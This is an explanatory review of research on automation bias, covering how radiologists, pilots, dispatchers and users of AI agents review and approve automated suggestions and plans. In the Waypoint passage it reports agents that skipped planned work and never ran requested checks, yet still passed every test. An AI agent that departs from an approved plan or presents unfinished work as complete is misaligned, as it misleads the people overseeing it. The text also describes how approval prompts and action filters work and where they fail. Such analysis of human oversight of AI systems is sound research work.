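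The 9-point difference for correctly marked cancers can serve as a rough estimate of how the two groups differed in general. Subtracting it leaves about 16 points for unmarked cancers but only 4 for those marked in the wrong place. The program may therefore have misled readers mostly by marking nothing, which they could have taken as a sign that the woman was healthy; this would be an omission error rather than a commission error.

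Alberdi and colleagues also measured how visible the cancers were, which few of these studies did. They showed six experienced readers where each cancer was and asked them to estimate how many of their colleagues would recall it. The estimates correlated strongly (0.84) with the number of unaided readers who had recalled each cancer. Six of the cancers were probably impossible to see on the X-rays. Without those six, readers still recalled fewer unmarked cancers with the program (33%) than without it (54%), so invisible cancers do not explain the difference.

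Some readers did not notice how badly the program was performing. It missed two-thirds of the cancers in this set, compared with about a third or fewer when the same readers used it in an earlier trial. Of the ten readers who completed a questionnaire afterwards, four thought it had missed the same proportion as before, and five found its marks more useful. This is direct evidence that people can stay confident in an aid when they do not notice its errors.

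### When experience helps

Alberdi and colleagues did not separate readers by experience. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a 2023 experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did so with 27 radiologists. The radiologists classified 50 mammograms by how suspicious they looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were right, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

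| Experience | Correct with right suggestion | Correct with wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The most experienced radiologists were better at resisting wrong suggestions, but they still classified fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a paper from five radiology societies, cites this result to question the assumption that a radiologist and an AI tool will catch each other's mistakes.

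The table compares wrong suggestions with right ones rather than with no suggestion, so part of each fall is the loss of help a right suggestion would have given. This could exaggerate the benefit of experience. Suppose that, without suggestions, inexperienced radiologists would classify 55% of the mammograms correctly and very experienced ones 75%. Wrong suggestions would then lower accuracy by about 35 points in the first group and 30 in the second, a much smaller gap than the one between the table's falls of 60 and 37 points. These unaided figures are invented, but the experiment cannot rule out something similar.

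*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a newer study, did measure how the same readers performed without AI. Nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in arteries, in brain scans with and without AI that sometimes marked harmless features. On scans where the AI marked harmless features, inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable without it but only seven with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, while very experienced readers rated 19 as unremarkable both times. With so few ratings, the study cannot rule out a modest effect on the most experienced readers.

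Experience may have helped so much here because of the kind of error involved. The false alarms included a funnel-shaped widening where a small artery branches off, and an artery that divides and rejoins. A specialist who knows these harmless variations can recognise them on the scan, so an expert may easily spot an error that is subtle for a beginner.

Training also seemed to help in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, an experiment on breast imaging with 20 trainee radiologists. The odds ratio for error was 0.09 for the more advanced trainees compared with the less advanced ones. At that ratio, if half of the less advanced group made an error, about 8% of the more advanced group would. But the sample was small, and the trainees read written descriptions instead of images.

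The evidence that expertise can fail to protect people comes partly from the same breast-screening program. In an earlier trial, 50 readers had each examined 180 cases, 60 of them cancers, with and without its marks. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions*, reanalysed the results. They measured each reader's skill as

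sensitivity + specificity − 1,

where sensitivity is the share of cancers the reader recalled and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader did not recall. A reader who makes no mistakes scores 1, while one who recalls women at random scores about 0.

The program slightly helped the 44 less skilled readers with the 45 easier cancers, raising the share they recalled by 1.6 percentage points. But when the six most skilled readers used it, the share of the 15 difficult cancers they recalled fell by 14.5 points. The program tended to fail where readers most needed help, correctly marking 37 of the easier cancers but only four of the difficult ones.

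Chance may account for some of this loss. The researchers identified the six best readers from their results without the program, and some of those readers had probably been lucky. Without the program, the six recalled 40% of the difficult cancers, compared with 29% for everyone else. A fall of 14.5 percentage points would bring them to about 26%, close to the others, as one would expect if much of their advantage had been luck. Povyakalo and colleagues considered this explanation but thought it unlikely to have had a significant influence. The finding also needs a new test because they chose how to divide the readers and the cases after seeing the results.

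*Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites chest X-ray research in which clinicians, including experts, followed wrong AI advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. It also cites a pathology study in which an AI assistant improved overall performance, but readers followed its wrong suggestions on hard cases.

These results suggest that experience protects people when it lets them recognise the particular error. It may help much less when the evidence is ambiguous even to a specialist. No study here tested this directly by giving beginners and experts wrong advice with errors at several measured levels of visibility.

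Studies of language models provide weaker evidence than their large effect sizes might imply. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* reports that when a model gave a biased answer, physicians' own answers were much more likely to stay the same or get worse (odds ratio 46, confidence interval 6 to 5,868). But a physician who ignored the model would also keep the same answer, so this measure does not show how many were misled. The physicians rated the biased answers poorly, which suggests that many noticed a problem. Seeing the model's reasoning did not improve their results.

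*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports a larger experiment with 223 health professionals. When the AI's recommendations were wrong, their accuracy fell significantly below what they achieved without AI. The icing simulator showed the same pattern with much older tools.

### From diagnoses to plans

Most of these aids identified a condition, such as a fault or a tumour, whereas a planning aid proposes an action. The command display in the icing experiment was the most like a planning aid, and its errors were the most harmful. Manzey and colleagues describe a similar result from a 2007 study by Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, who simulated command-and-control decisions. Wrong advice reduced accuracy most when the aid recommended a single best decision.

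When an aid gives a wrong diagnosis, evidence against it is often already available. In the life-support simulation, anyone who read the nitrogen flow correctly could tell the aid was wrong. But on the Cheyenne flight, no display could show whether the gap between the storms would stay open. People who overlook a contradiction in a reading they have opened will probably also overlook a risk that no reading shows.

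People can sometimes recover from a wrong first decision, but these experiments mostly did not measure recovery. Pilot C8 chose a western route knowing that he might have to change it as the weather developed. Students in the first life-support experiment could order another repair if the first one did not work, but the researchers judged each diagnosis by the first order alone. In the second, they stopped the simulation as soon as the student decided. The medical experiments have a similar limitation. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomized studies of language-model support used fixed written cases or structured tasks instead of a consultation in progress.

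Alberdi and colleagues' use of experienced judges would transfer well to planning. Researchers could show dispatchers a set of flawed routes, explain each flaw, and ask how many of their colleagues would notice it. They could then give other dispatchers the same flights, with or without the computer's suggestion, and test whether the suggestion has the most influence on flights where the judges expected few colleagues to notice the flaw.

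## Experiments on reviewing plans written by AI agents

Many AI agents, programs that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, write a plan and wait for a person to approve it before they act. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes this process in coding agents. The agent reads the relevant files, runs commands to trace how data moves through the program, and drafts a document listing the files it will change and how. The developer can accept the plan, ask for changes or, in some tools, edit it directly.

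The developer is in much the same position as the pilots who received a route automatically. Both judge a finished proposal before working out their own, and its main weakness may be an unstated assumption. One developer told Felder and colleagues about a plan that could not have worked because of a network restriction mentioned only deep in another team's documentation. The plan made sense given what the agent had read, just as the eastern route was clear of storms in the forecast the program had used.

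Agents' plans also differ from flight routes in ways that should make errors harder to catch. They are written in prose, so a step such as "update the search page" can mean several things. Pilots fly the route themselves, but a person who approves an agent's plan leaves the agent to carry it out, and the agent may skip a step or do it differently from how it reads. The person approving the plan, unlike a flight dispatcher, is often not an expert. Someone who asks an agent to exchange money, for example, may know little about currency trading or the agent.

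### Six everyday tasks

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people from an online panel six simulated errands to complete with an agent. The agent ran on GPT-3.5, a long-outdated OpenAI model, so the results are better evidence of how people review plans than of how well agents write them. About half the participants could edit the plan, and the rest had to accept it as written. Within each half, some could check and correct every action as the agent carried out the plan, while others left the execution to the agent. All participants said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

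Three of the plans were flawed. One request was to buy euros and then sell dollars, and the plan put both exchanges under a single main step. The agent could perform only one action per main step, so it made the first exchange and skipped the second. For a credit card payment, the request included only the last five digits of the card, and the plan had no step to look up the full number. The plan for a television repair ended with a step to notify the user, which none of the agent's tools could do. In the run printed in the paper, the agent submitted the repair request twice.

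These errors were all subtle. The plans read well, and a person could find the flaw only by comparing the text with what the software could do. Participants could make this comparison because a tutorial had explained the one-action rule and a button showed the available actions.

The table covers the 127 people who could not edit the plans and so all judged the same ones. The last column gives the success rate when the agent both planned and acted without help.

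| Task | Plan | People who distrusted it | Success without help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two currency exchanges | Flawed | 16% | 0% |
| Credit card payment | Flawed | 16% | 78% |
| Television repair | Flawed | 6% | 44% |
| Alarm clock | Sound | 5% | 95% |
| Return flight | Sound | 14% | 98% |
| Trip to Japan | Sound | 19% | 6% |

On average, people distrusted 13% of the flawed plans and 13% of the sound ones, so their trust did not indicate whether a plan was sound.

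He and colleagues' own measure, calibrated trust, gives the same result. It scores 1 when a person trusts a sound plan or distrusts a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose someone ignores the content and trusts a share t of all plans. Since half the plans were sound, the expected score is

0.5 × t + 0.5 × (1 − t) = 0.5,

whatever t is. The participants' average was 0.50. He and colleagues also report a strong correlation (0.72) between a plan's quality and calibrated trust, but this is almost inevitable when people trust nearly everything. The correlation between quality and trust itself was only 0.06.

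The currency task is the clearest case of overreliance, because the plan always failed and 84% of people trusted it. People who trusted the credit card plan were usually right about the outcome, even though the researchers had marked the plan as flawed. The plan for the trip to Japan was sound, but the agent usually chose an itinerary that did not match the request, so even a perfect review of the plan would not have prevented the failure.

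The flawed plans also happened to be for the three tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, which should, if anything, have made participants more suspicious of them. He et al. suggest that the flawed plans misled people because they looked plausible. This may well be right, but the experiment had no implausible plan for comparison, since every plan was well organised and covered most of the request. It also had no participants who did the tasks without a plan, though a person making two exchanges by hand would be unlikely to forget one of them.

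### When changing the plan helped

Of the 121 people who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. To fix the plan for the currency task, they had to split its main step in two, and the interface had a button for this. Most people still missed the flaw, though success rose from zero to 10% among those who left the actions to the agent and to 13% among those who checked them.

Editing made the sound plans worse. The drop was largest on the alarm task, where success fell from 95% to 75% when the agent acted alone and from 89% to 82% when people checked its actions. We would expect this if reviewers can't tell which plans need repair, because changing a sound plan is unlikely to improve it and may make it worse.

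Checking the actions helped more with the trip to Japan, where people could see the agent's choice of itinerary on the screen and compare it with the request. Among those with unedited plans, success rose from 6% to 23%, but more than three-quarters still ended up with the wrong trip.

Across all six tasks, average success ranged from 47% to 56% in the four groups, with no reliable difference between them. People who could edit plans found the work more mentally demanding and frustrating, and were less confident in the plans. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)."

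### Asking what a plan assumes

A well-chosen question might direct people to a flaw they cannot find by reading a plan. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested this with 214 people and five writing tasks. Each task came with a plan and a finished draft that followed it, both written by GPT-4o. Two of the plans were sound. The other three each contained one plausible error: a misguided step, a missing step, or irrelevant extra steps.

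In the task with the misguided step, participants were preparing a report on user reviews of a productivity app. The plan included the step "Emphasize commonly cited positives", although many reviewers complained of unreliable syncing and vanishing reminders. The resulting draft described a largely positive experience. The instruction sounds reasonable by itself, and participants had to read nearly 1,000 words of reviews to see how much it left out.

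Participants rated how close the plan and draft were to being ready, and then most answered questions about the plan. The questions were a cognitive forcing function, an interface step that makes the user reason about a proposal before continuing. Afterwards everyone rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted a case as overreliance if the plan was flawed and the feedback missed the error.

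One group answered the Assumptions questions, about what the AI must have assumed when it wrote a particular step. For example, one step in the plan for a library notice was to keep the tone informative, friendly and short. Participants could answer that a friendly tone suits a wide range of readers or that formal language adds authority, or write their own answer. Another group answered the WhatIf questions, in which they picked the most critical step and described what would happen if it failed or changed. A participant might pick the step that listed the library's new services and answer that readers wouldn't learn about the longer opening hours. A third group answered both sets of questions, and a fourth only clicked a button to proceed.

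Overreliance was lowest in the Assumptions group and highest in the WhatIf group (p = 0.008). The published effect size implies a gap of about 20 percentage points at most. No other difference was significant, including the one between Assumptions and no questions. Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the Assumptions questions reduced overreliance most effectively, but the results show only that they reduced it more than the WhatIf questions did.

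A further analysis, which took account of differences between participants, seems to contradict even that. It covers all five tasks and estimates the share of correct judgements:

| Questions | Correct judgements, as published | If the coding is reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions | 33% | 67% |
| Both | 42% | 58% |
| None | 52% | 48% |
| WhatIf | 58% | 42% |

As published, the analysis ranks the best group in the simple comparison as the worst. It also shows people judging flawed work more accurately than sound work, again the opposite of the simple comparison. The most likely explanation is that the researchers swapped the codes for right and wrong answers. Reversing the percentages restores the original order of all four groups. Even so, the paper gives two p-values for Assumptions against no questions, 0.002 and 0.33, and a correction for multiple comparisons can't explain so large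 a difference. It is therefore unclear whether the questions are better than no questions.

Questions about assumptions could help reviewers because they target flaws that a reader can't see on the page. One of the twelve people the researchers interviewed had skimmed the app report without knowing where to start, but when asked about assumptions, noticed that the AI seemed to be relying on information it did not have. On the Cheyenne flight, a similar question would have been what the eastern route assumed about the storms. But GPT-4o also wrote the suggested answers to the Assumptions questions, and software that fails to recognise an assumption when planning may also leave it out of the answers.

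The questions added little work. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the four groups, and people found answering only the Assumptions questions less demanding than answering both sets.

Participants rated the two sets of questions together as significantly more helpful than either set alone, but overreliance was lowest with Assumptions alone. Ghosh and colleagues also say that users found WhatIf more helpful than Assumptions, but that difference was not significant. Of the twelve interviewees, six preferred Assumptions overall and four preferred WhatIf. A designer who relied on users' opinions would probably have chosen the longer, combined set without getting better reviews of the plans.

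The study can't show which kinds of error are hardest to catch, because each kind appeared in only one task. If people overlooked the missing step more often than the misguided one, the subject or length of the material could be the reason.

### How developers review plans at work

Felder and colleagues interviewed ten software practitioners about the plans they review at work. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them or just approving them. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand, often because they could undo the result or expected to inspect the code later. One practitioner spent less than five minutes on a plan but read the code line by line. Another barely read the code because they had already seen the changes in the plan. A quick review of the plan or the code can work if the other is reviewed thoroughly, but a team whose members have different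 habits may review neither thoroughly.

The researchers then asked 16 developers to plan two new features for a bookmark manager. Each developer used an ordinary plan mode for one feature and Waypoint, the researchers' own tool, for the other. Waypoint lists a plan's assumptions with the evidence for each, and lets the developer comment on specific passages. Reviewing and revising, including the agent's revision time, took an average of 18.0 minutes with Waypoint and 8.2 minutes without it. Developers using Waypoint asked for more tests and corrected the software's intended behaviour more often.

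They were also more willing to let the agent carry out the plan, but they did no better on a three-question quiz about the plan and the existing code. With so few questions and only 16 people, the experiment may have missed some gain in understanding. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the experiment can't show whether the extra ten minutes would have helped developers catch one.

Agents then carried out all 32 accepted plans. They fulfilled 31 of the 33 requests that developers had added while reviewing the Waypoint plans, but only 11 of the 18 added to the ordinary ones. Most of the failures in the ordinary plans involved tests or checks that the agent never ran. In one case the agent stopped after finishing the server code and left out the planned web and mobile changes. Its work still passed every test the researchers had written for that feature.

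*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which experienced developers treated a plan as a "faithful proxy" for what the agent would do. With seven of 18 requests unfulfilled, that looks risky, because a developer can correct a plan properly and still not get the change.

Figures on everyday use suggest that people do reject some plans. According to Anthropic's announcement *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent reject 39% of plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action, such as running a command. Felder and colleagues cite a different coding system, HULA, whose users approved 82% of plans.

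However, a rejection may just be a request for changes. In Felder and colleagues' experiment, developers sent back 21 of the 39 plans that the ordinary plan modes produced, and they accepted a later version every time. To estimate overreliance, we would need to know how many of the approved plans were flawed, which neither usage figure measures.

### Whether people can keep up

Mitchell and colleagues argue that agents produce actions and text faster than anyone can meaningfully review them, and that people who have to approve one request after another stop paying attention. Following Bainbridge, they also argue that long use of automation weakens the skills a reviewer needs.

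Suppose an agent takes 200 actions in an hour and a proper check of each takes 30 seconds. The checks would take 100 minutes, longer than the work itself. Frequent approvals also remove much of the benefit of having an agent. As Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* points out, a user who must approve every step can't start a large task and walk away.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study to measure how well people review single actions. Partway through each session, the text of one approval request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic does not say whether it chose the timing at random, so the testers who reached 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. The testers also worked in a test environment with none of their own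 files at risk, and Anthropic was arguing for an automatic alternative. Even allowing generously for these limitations, 13.6% is very low.

Although anyone who read the command could have seen the danger, 86% of testers approved it. This counts against the common view that people reject plainly wrong proposals. People may not check for even obvious errors when almost every request is routine.

A common reply is that people should review only the steps that matter. In Anthropic's auto mode, a program checks each action and blocks those that look irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the same study. Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding but goes back to checking each item when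 the agent reviews code for him, because that work affects other teams. Felder and colleagues likewise argue that the amount of review should depend on the risk.

This arrangement could make a reviewer's job much easier. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, and a filter refers 89% of the dangerous actions and 5% of the routine ones to a person, that person sees about 51 requests per 1,000 actions. About one in 57 of those requests is dangerous, instead of one in 1,000 without the filter. The person would need to catch only about 15% of the dangerous actions referred to them to match the testers, who caught 13.6% when they had to review everything.

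The argument for reviewing only consequential steps is weaker for subtle errors, because a flawed plan can consist entirely of harmless-looking actions. A filter that looks for destructive commands would not stop an agent from writing a one-sided report on an app or making one currency exchange instead of two. Because the mistake is in the plan, a person who reviews only consequential steps would need to treat approving the plan as one of them.

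## What incident reports and aids in airline use show

In most of the experiments, the researchers knew which proposals were wrong. At work, people often discover an error only after someone has acted on it. An official investigation can then trace how the error got past each person who might have stopped it. The best-documented aviation cases involve errors in computed weights rather than routes. Pilots use the aircraft's weight to choose take-off thrust and speeds, so a wrong weight can make a plan wrong even when the rest of it is calculated correctly.

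### A load sheet with too many children

On 21 July 2020, a TUI Boeing 737 left Birmingham for Palma de Mallorca with 187 passengers. The UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that it weighed 1,244 kg more than its load sheet stated. According to the AAIB's *Boeing 737-8K5, G-TAWG* (2021), the airline had recently upgraded its reservation system, and the programmers worked in a country where "Miss" meant a child and "Ms" a woman. The software therefore gave 38 women a child's standard weight of 35 kg instead of 69 kg. (Thirty-eight such errors should come to 1,292 kg, a small inconsistency that the investigators leave unexplained.)

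Before departure, the pilots compared the load sheet with the flight plan, which gave the expected weight. The last column below shows the load sheet corrected using the AAIB's figures.

| | Flight plan | Load sheet | Corrected load sheet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take-off weight | 66,495 kg | 64,889 kg | 66,133 kg |
| Children | 29 | 65 | 27 |

The pilots noticed both differences. The commander recalled thinking that 65 children was high but plausible, because passengers had cancelled and changed trips at short notice before the pandemic grounded the airline. He was also used to seeing expected and actual weights differ. After a brief discussion, the crew attributed the lower weight to the different mix of passengers and accepted the load sheet.

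The load sheet showed 36 more children than planned. Counting each as 34 kg lighter than a woman explained 1,224 kg of the 1,606 kg gap in weight. But the same fault had produced both the extra children and the lower weight, so their agreement was not evidence that either was right. The pilots then calculated the take-off settings independently, as their procedures required, but both started from the wrong weight. A look around the cabin would have been a better check, because the load sheet implied that more than a third of the passengers were children, when the true share was about one in seven.

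The error's symptoms were noticeable although its cause was subtle. The pilots had no reason to prefer the right explanation, but other people in the company did. Eleven days earlier, a flight dispatcher and a systems manager had spotted a woman listed as a child, and a check turned up two more. Staff began correcting bookings by hand, and on 17 July the programmers added software that changed the titles automatically, though it could not alter the booking of anyone who had already checked in. Online check-in for the Palma flight opened early on a Monday, after a weekend when the teams making the manual corrections were off. The airline had asked check-in staff to look out for the problem, but the AAIB mentions no warning to pilots. A pilot who knew of the fault would probably have found 65 children much less plausible.

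Nothing during the flight revealed the mistake to the crew. Their take-off speeds were one knot too low, and they set the engines' fan speed to 88.3%, when the true weight and the 5-knot tailwind they had allowed for required 88.9%. But the air was calm, so 88.2% would have been enough, and their allowance for wind happened to offset the weight error.

### Larger errors that also got through

On 26 January 2023, two Alaska Airlines 737s bound for Hawaii scraped their tails on the runway at Seattle, six minutes apart. A faulty update to the airline's take-off software had sent the pilots weights that were far too low, so they used too little thrust and raised the nose too early. In AviationPros' *After Alaska Airlines Planes Bump Runway, a Scramble to ‘Pull the Plug'*, an Alaska captain put the error at 20,000 to 30,000 pounds, on aircraft weighing 150,000 to 170,000 pounds. Flightradar24's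 *Two Alaska Airlines 737s suffer tail strikes within minutes of each other* gives a maximum of 20,000 pounds. An error of 20,000 pounds would still be at least 12% of the weight, compared with about 2% at Birmingham. These details are less certain than those of the TUI case because they come from the airline, pilots and press accounts rather than an investigators' report.

Bret Peyton, the airline's director of operations on duty that morning, said that several crews noticed the error and told dispatch. He put the discovery at around 8:45, and the first of the two aircraft took off at 8:48. Peyton halted all departures for 22 minutes while staff found a workaround.

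Thirty of the day's 727 flights took off with wrong data, but the share of crews who caught the error is unknown because nobody has published how many objected. The share who missed it would be six in seven if five crews objected, but half if thirty did. There is also no sign that crews reliably caught the largest errors. According to Mentour Pilot's *How Alaska Airlines reacted to two 737 tail strikes*, most of the other 28 flights had smaller errors than the two that scraped their tails.

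The standard cockpit check was poorly suited to this fault. The first officer reads each figure aloud and the captain verifies it, which catches a misreading but not a wrong number in the message. To catch a wrong number, pilots rely on judging whether the figure "looks about right". The Alaska captain said the data was accurate 99.8% of the time. If that is taken literally, a pilot who makes 300 flights a year would see a wrong figure about once every twenty months. The weight figure for a full 737 with 20,000 pounds missing also probably looks much like the correct figure for a 737 on a shorter, emptier flight.

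People can miss even larger errors, including ones that software did not cause. The Dutch Safety Board's *Erroneous takeoff performance calculation Boeing 777* (2023) traces a tail strike at Amsterdam to a human error made mainly under time pressure. According to *B773, Amsterdam Netherlands, 2017*, a summary of the case, a load controller corrected the computer's load sheet by hand after one passenger failed to board, but wrote 229,075 kg instead of 299,075 kg. This understated the aircraft's weight by 70 tonnes, almost a quarter, and the original figure was still visible. The crew used the wrong figure and did not notice during the take-off run that they had too little thrust.

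Timing may help explain such lapses. SKYbrary's *Use of Erroneous Parameters at Takeoff* notes that crews often receive the final weight only shortly before departure and must enter it under strong time pressure. Some flight computers also accept weights and speeds that are inconsistent with each other.

### A ship 17 miles off course

Checks that depend on the source they are meant to test also failed on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, which ran aground near Nantucket in June 1995, about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. The US transport safety board's report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (NTSB, 1997), explains that an antenna cable came loose 52 minutes after the ship left Bermuda. The GPS receiver, which normally fixed the ship's position by satellite, switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from speed and heading without allowing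 for wind or current.

The receiver chirped for one second and displayed the small letters "DR" and "SOL" in the chart room, behind the main console. The console's display did not visibly change, and nobody noticed for more than 34 hours.

An alarm should have sounded if the position from the receiver, G, and the autopilot's own dead-reckoned position, A, differed by more than 200 metres:

|G − A| > 200 m.

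With satellite data, the GPS receiver's position, G, would stay close to the true position, so a growing difference would reveal a problem. After the cable came loose, both positions came from the same speed and compass readings. Both were wrong by the same drift, so the difference between them did not reveal the error. The officers also plotted the ship's position on a paper chart every hour, as the master required, but they took the coordinates from the GPS receiver. Only a separate source, such as the ship's Loran-C radio navigation system, could have exposed the error. The NTSB concluded that the officers were not deliberately comparing the GPS and Loran-C positions.

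### How far case reports can be trusted

Hindsight makes the ship's error look more obvious than it was. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the signs that the second officer missed on the last watch. He did not see an expected buoy, and lookouts reported red lights and then blue and white water ahead. Together these signs all suggest that the ship was in the wrong place, but they came over more than an hour, while the map showed the ship on course. He also thought the radar might have failed to pick up the buoy. This only partly excuses him, because he told the master that he had seen the buoy.

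Testimony after an accident can be unreliable too. The chief officer said that the Loran-C and GPS positions were about a mile apart at 17:00 and 18:00 on the last day. If the ship drifted at a steady rate, the gap would already have been about 14 miles.

Errors that people catch in time seldom lead to an investigation. After the dispatcher spotted the first woman listed as a child, nobody filed a safety report, and the error became public only because the later flight went wrong. Errors that people miss can also go unrecorded if they do no harm. The investigators in *B733, Chambery France, 2012*, another take-off case, thought that similar events might have gone unnoticed because a weak take-off is often hard to recognise. At Alaska, 28 of the 30 flights with wrong data had no tail strike. Accident reports therefore include too few caught errors and too few harmless missed ones to show how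 often people detect errors.

A single case also has no comparison group. The TUI pilots may have trusted the load sheet because a computer produced it, or they might have accepted a clerk's figure just as readily, as the crew at Amsterdam did. The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on automation as one cause of the grounding, alongside poor training and poor design, but nobody can rerun the voyage with a better display to see how much each contributed. The reports do establish that several people can each make a real check and still pass a wrong figure if every check relies on the same faulty information.

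### Software that suggests routes to dispatchers

Airlines also use aids that are much more like the program in the flight-planning experiments. Alaska Airlines was the first to adopt Flyways, made by Air Space Intelligence. Flyways predicts weather and traffic across US airspace more than eight hours ahead and alerts a dispatcher when it finds a better route for a planned or active flight. The dispatcher decides whether to use the route. Dispatchers hold a federal licence and share legal responsibility for the flight with its pilots (Fortune, 2021).

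Before Flyways, Kwon reports in *Aerospace America*, each dispatcher planned about 20 flights, gathering winds, weather and airspace restrictions from many separate web pages. Putting these on one screen should make some checks quicker. Checking a suggestion by working out an alternative would still be slow, because many of the routes are new. In Popular Science's *Alaska Airlines is using artificial intelligence to craft flight plans*, an Alaska manager says a person would need 30 or 40 minutes to devise such a route. If Flyways offers a route for 11 to 13 of a dispatcher's 20 flights, devising each one by hand would take between five and nine hours. Dispatchers must therefore usually judge the finished route, much as the pilots with automatic suggestions did.

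Dispatchers also judge the suggested route against a forecast. In a podcast interview quoted in Michigan Public's *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace* (2026), Air Space Intelligence's chief executive said that users who had worked from static displays for 10 or 20 years now decide from "a predictive picture". This may well be an improvement, but it makes a dispatcher's judgement depend on the same predictions as the suggested route. Peyton recalls that Alaska's dispatchers were sceptical at first but accepted the system fairly quickly once they saw results. Savings in time and fuel are good evidence that the routes are usually efficient, but little evidence of how dispatchers would handle a rare bad one.

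Delta and United now use Flyways too, and the US Federal Aviation Administration has given the software's maker an $875 million contract to help modernise the nation's airspace.

### What an acceptance rate leaves unknown

During a six-month trial in 2020, the Flyways software found a possible saving for 64% of Alaska's mainline flights, and dispatchers accepted 32% of its recommendations, according to Alaska Airlines (2021). If the software made one recommendation per flight, dispatchers would have used its route on about 20% of flights. Alaska Airlines later reported that Flyways offered an option for 55% of flights, but this figure doesn't measure how often dispatchers accepted those options.

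Newer trials of a different kind of suggestion had very different rates. Google and American Airlines tested routes that avoid forming contrails, the icy trails behind aircraft that can warm the climate. Newsday reports that the trial covered 2,400 flights from the US to Europe between January and May 2025, half of which had a contrail-avoiding option. Of those, 112 flew it, or about 9%. Google's *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific* reports a rate of roughly 80% in a trial with Cathay Pacific, or more than 80 of just over 100 targeted flights.

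American's staff may have had more reason to worry about extra fuel, or less time to consider the option, so the difference doesn't show that they were nine times as critical. American's dispatchers could also choose among several plans, some of which ignored contrails. *Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (2026) suggests that a full deployment might offer only plans that take contrails into account. Uptake would then rise even if dispatchers thought the plans were no better.

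The same paper describes two or three flights on which a dispatcher's edits put a contrail-avoiding plan through the region it was meant to avoid. The screen showed the region from above but not its altitude. Changing a suggestion therefore does not prove good judgement either.

The basic problem is that an acceptance rate mixes good and bad suggestions. Let q be the share of suggestions that are flawed, s the share of sound suggestions that dispatchers accept, and f the share of flawed ones they accept. The overall rate is

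(1 − q) × s + q × f.

Suppose that 10% of suggestions are flawed, an invented figure. An overall rate of 32% would then fit all of these cases:

| Dispatchers' judgement | Sound suggestions accepted | Flawed suggestions accepted | Share of accepted suggestions that are flawed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reject every flawed suggestion | 36% | 0% | 0% |
| Cannot tell them apart | 32% | 32% | 10% |
| Accept every flawed suggestion | 24% | 100% | 31% |

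The last row is an extreme case, but a milder one is easy to imagine. If the software underestimates a headwind, the affected route will look faster than it is, so the software will be more likely to suggest it and the dispatcher more likely to accept it.

When a dispatcher dismisses a suggestion, Flyways prompts them for the reason, such as weather, and Kwon reports that its developers use the answers to improve later suggestions. This should reduce the errors that dispatchers can see. But the answers provide no direct information about flawed routes that dispatchers accept, so subtle errors may remain.

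An airline could estimate the missing quantities q, s and f by having experienced dispatchers judge a random sample of past suggestions, with plenty of time and without knowing which ones their colleagues had accepted. The reviewers might miss the same flaws as their colleagues, so the airline would also need a simulator test with planted errors.

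## Tests of designs meant to help people reject a poor plan

An airline that found its dispatchers accepting flawed routes would have to change the software, the display, the procedure or the training. Researchers have proposed or tested changes of all four kinds. A design that makes people reject more bad advice can also slow them down or make them reject more good advice, so a useful test measures those effects too.

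### What the flight-planning researchers proposed in 1994

Layton and colleagues ended their paper with untested ideas for designers. Their main idea was that the computer should find the best plan in each solution class and let the user choose. For a single storm, the screen would show the best route north of it and the best route south. Sketching routes had led some pilots to look at the weather and ask which path would be better if the forecast was wrong. Layton and colleagues hoped that choosing between finished routes would prompt the same question.

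On the Cheyenne flight, the program's default limits ruled out the good western route, so this design would also have had to relax those limits for that class of routes and show the pilot which ones it had relaxed. Even then, seeing both routes might not have been enough for pilot A9, because a set of alternatives helps people find options and his mistake was in comparing them. He had drawn a western route himself and dropped it because of turbulence.

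Layton and colleagues also cautioned that people might fixate on the alternatives the computer offers, and so miss a better plan that isn't among them or fail to notice that a suggestion is poor.

NASA's Emergency Landing Planner lists alternatives, but it ranks landing sites by expected loss of life instead of taking one from each class. In *Evaluation of a recommender system for single pilot operations* (Dao, Koltai and colleagues, 2015), 35 airline pilots used it from the ground while helping a lone pilot through simulated emergencies. Over 80% said they had looked at another airport or runway before accepting the top choice, but 43% of those had looked at only one. The same airport could appear several times with different runways, so a longer list did not always contain more real alternatives.

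The script required everyone to end up with the top recommendation, so the exercise can't show whether pilots would have rejected a poor one. On 27% of trials, pilots did not report understanding why the planner ranked that recommendation first. One pilot complained, "No clue why the recommendations were picked."

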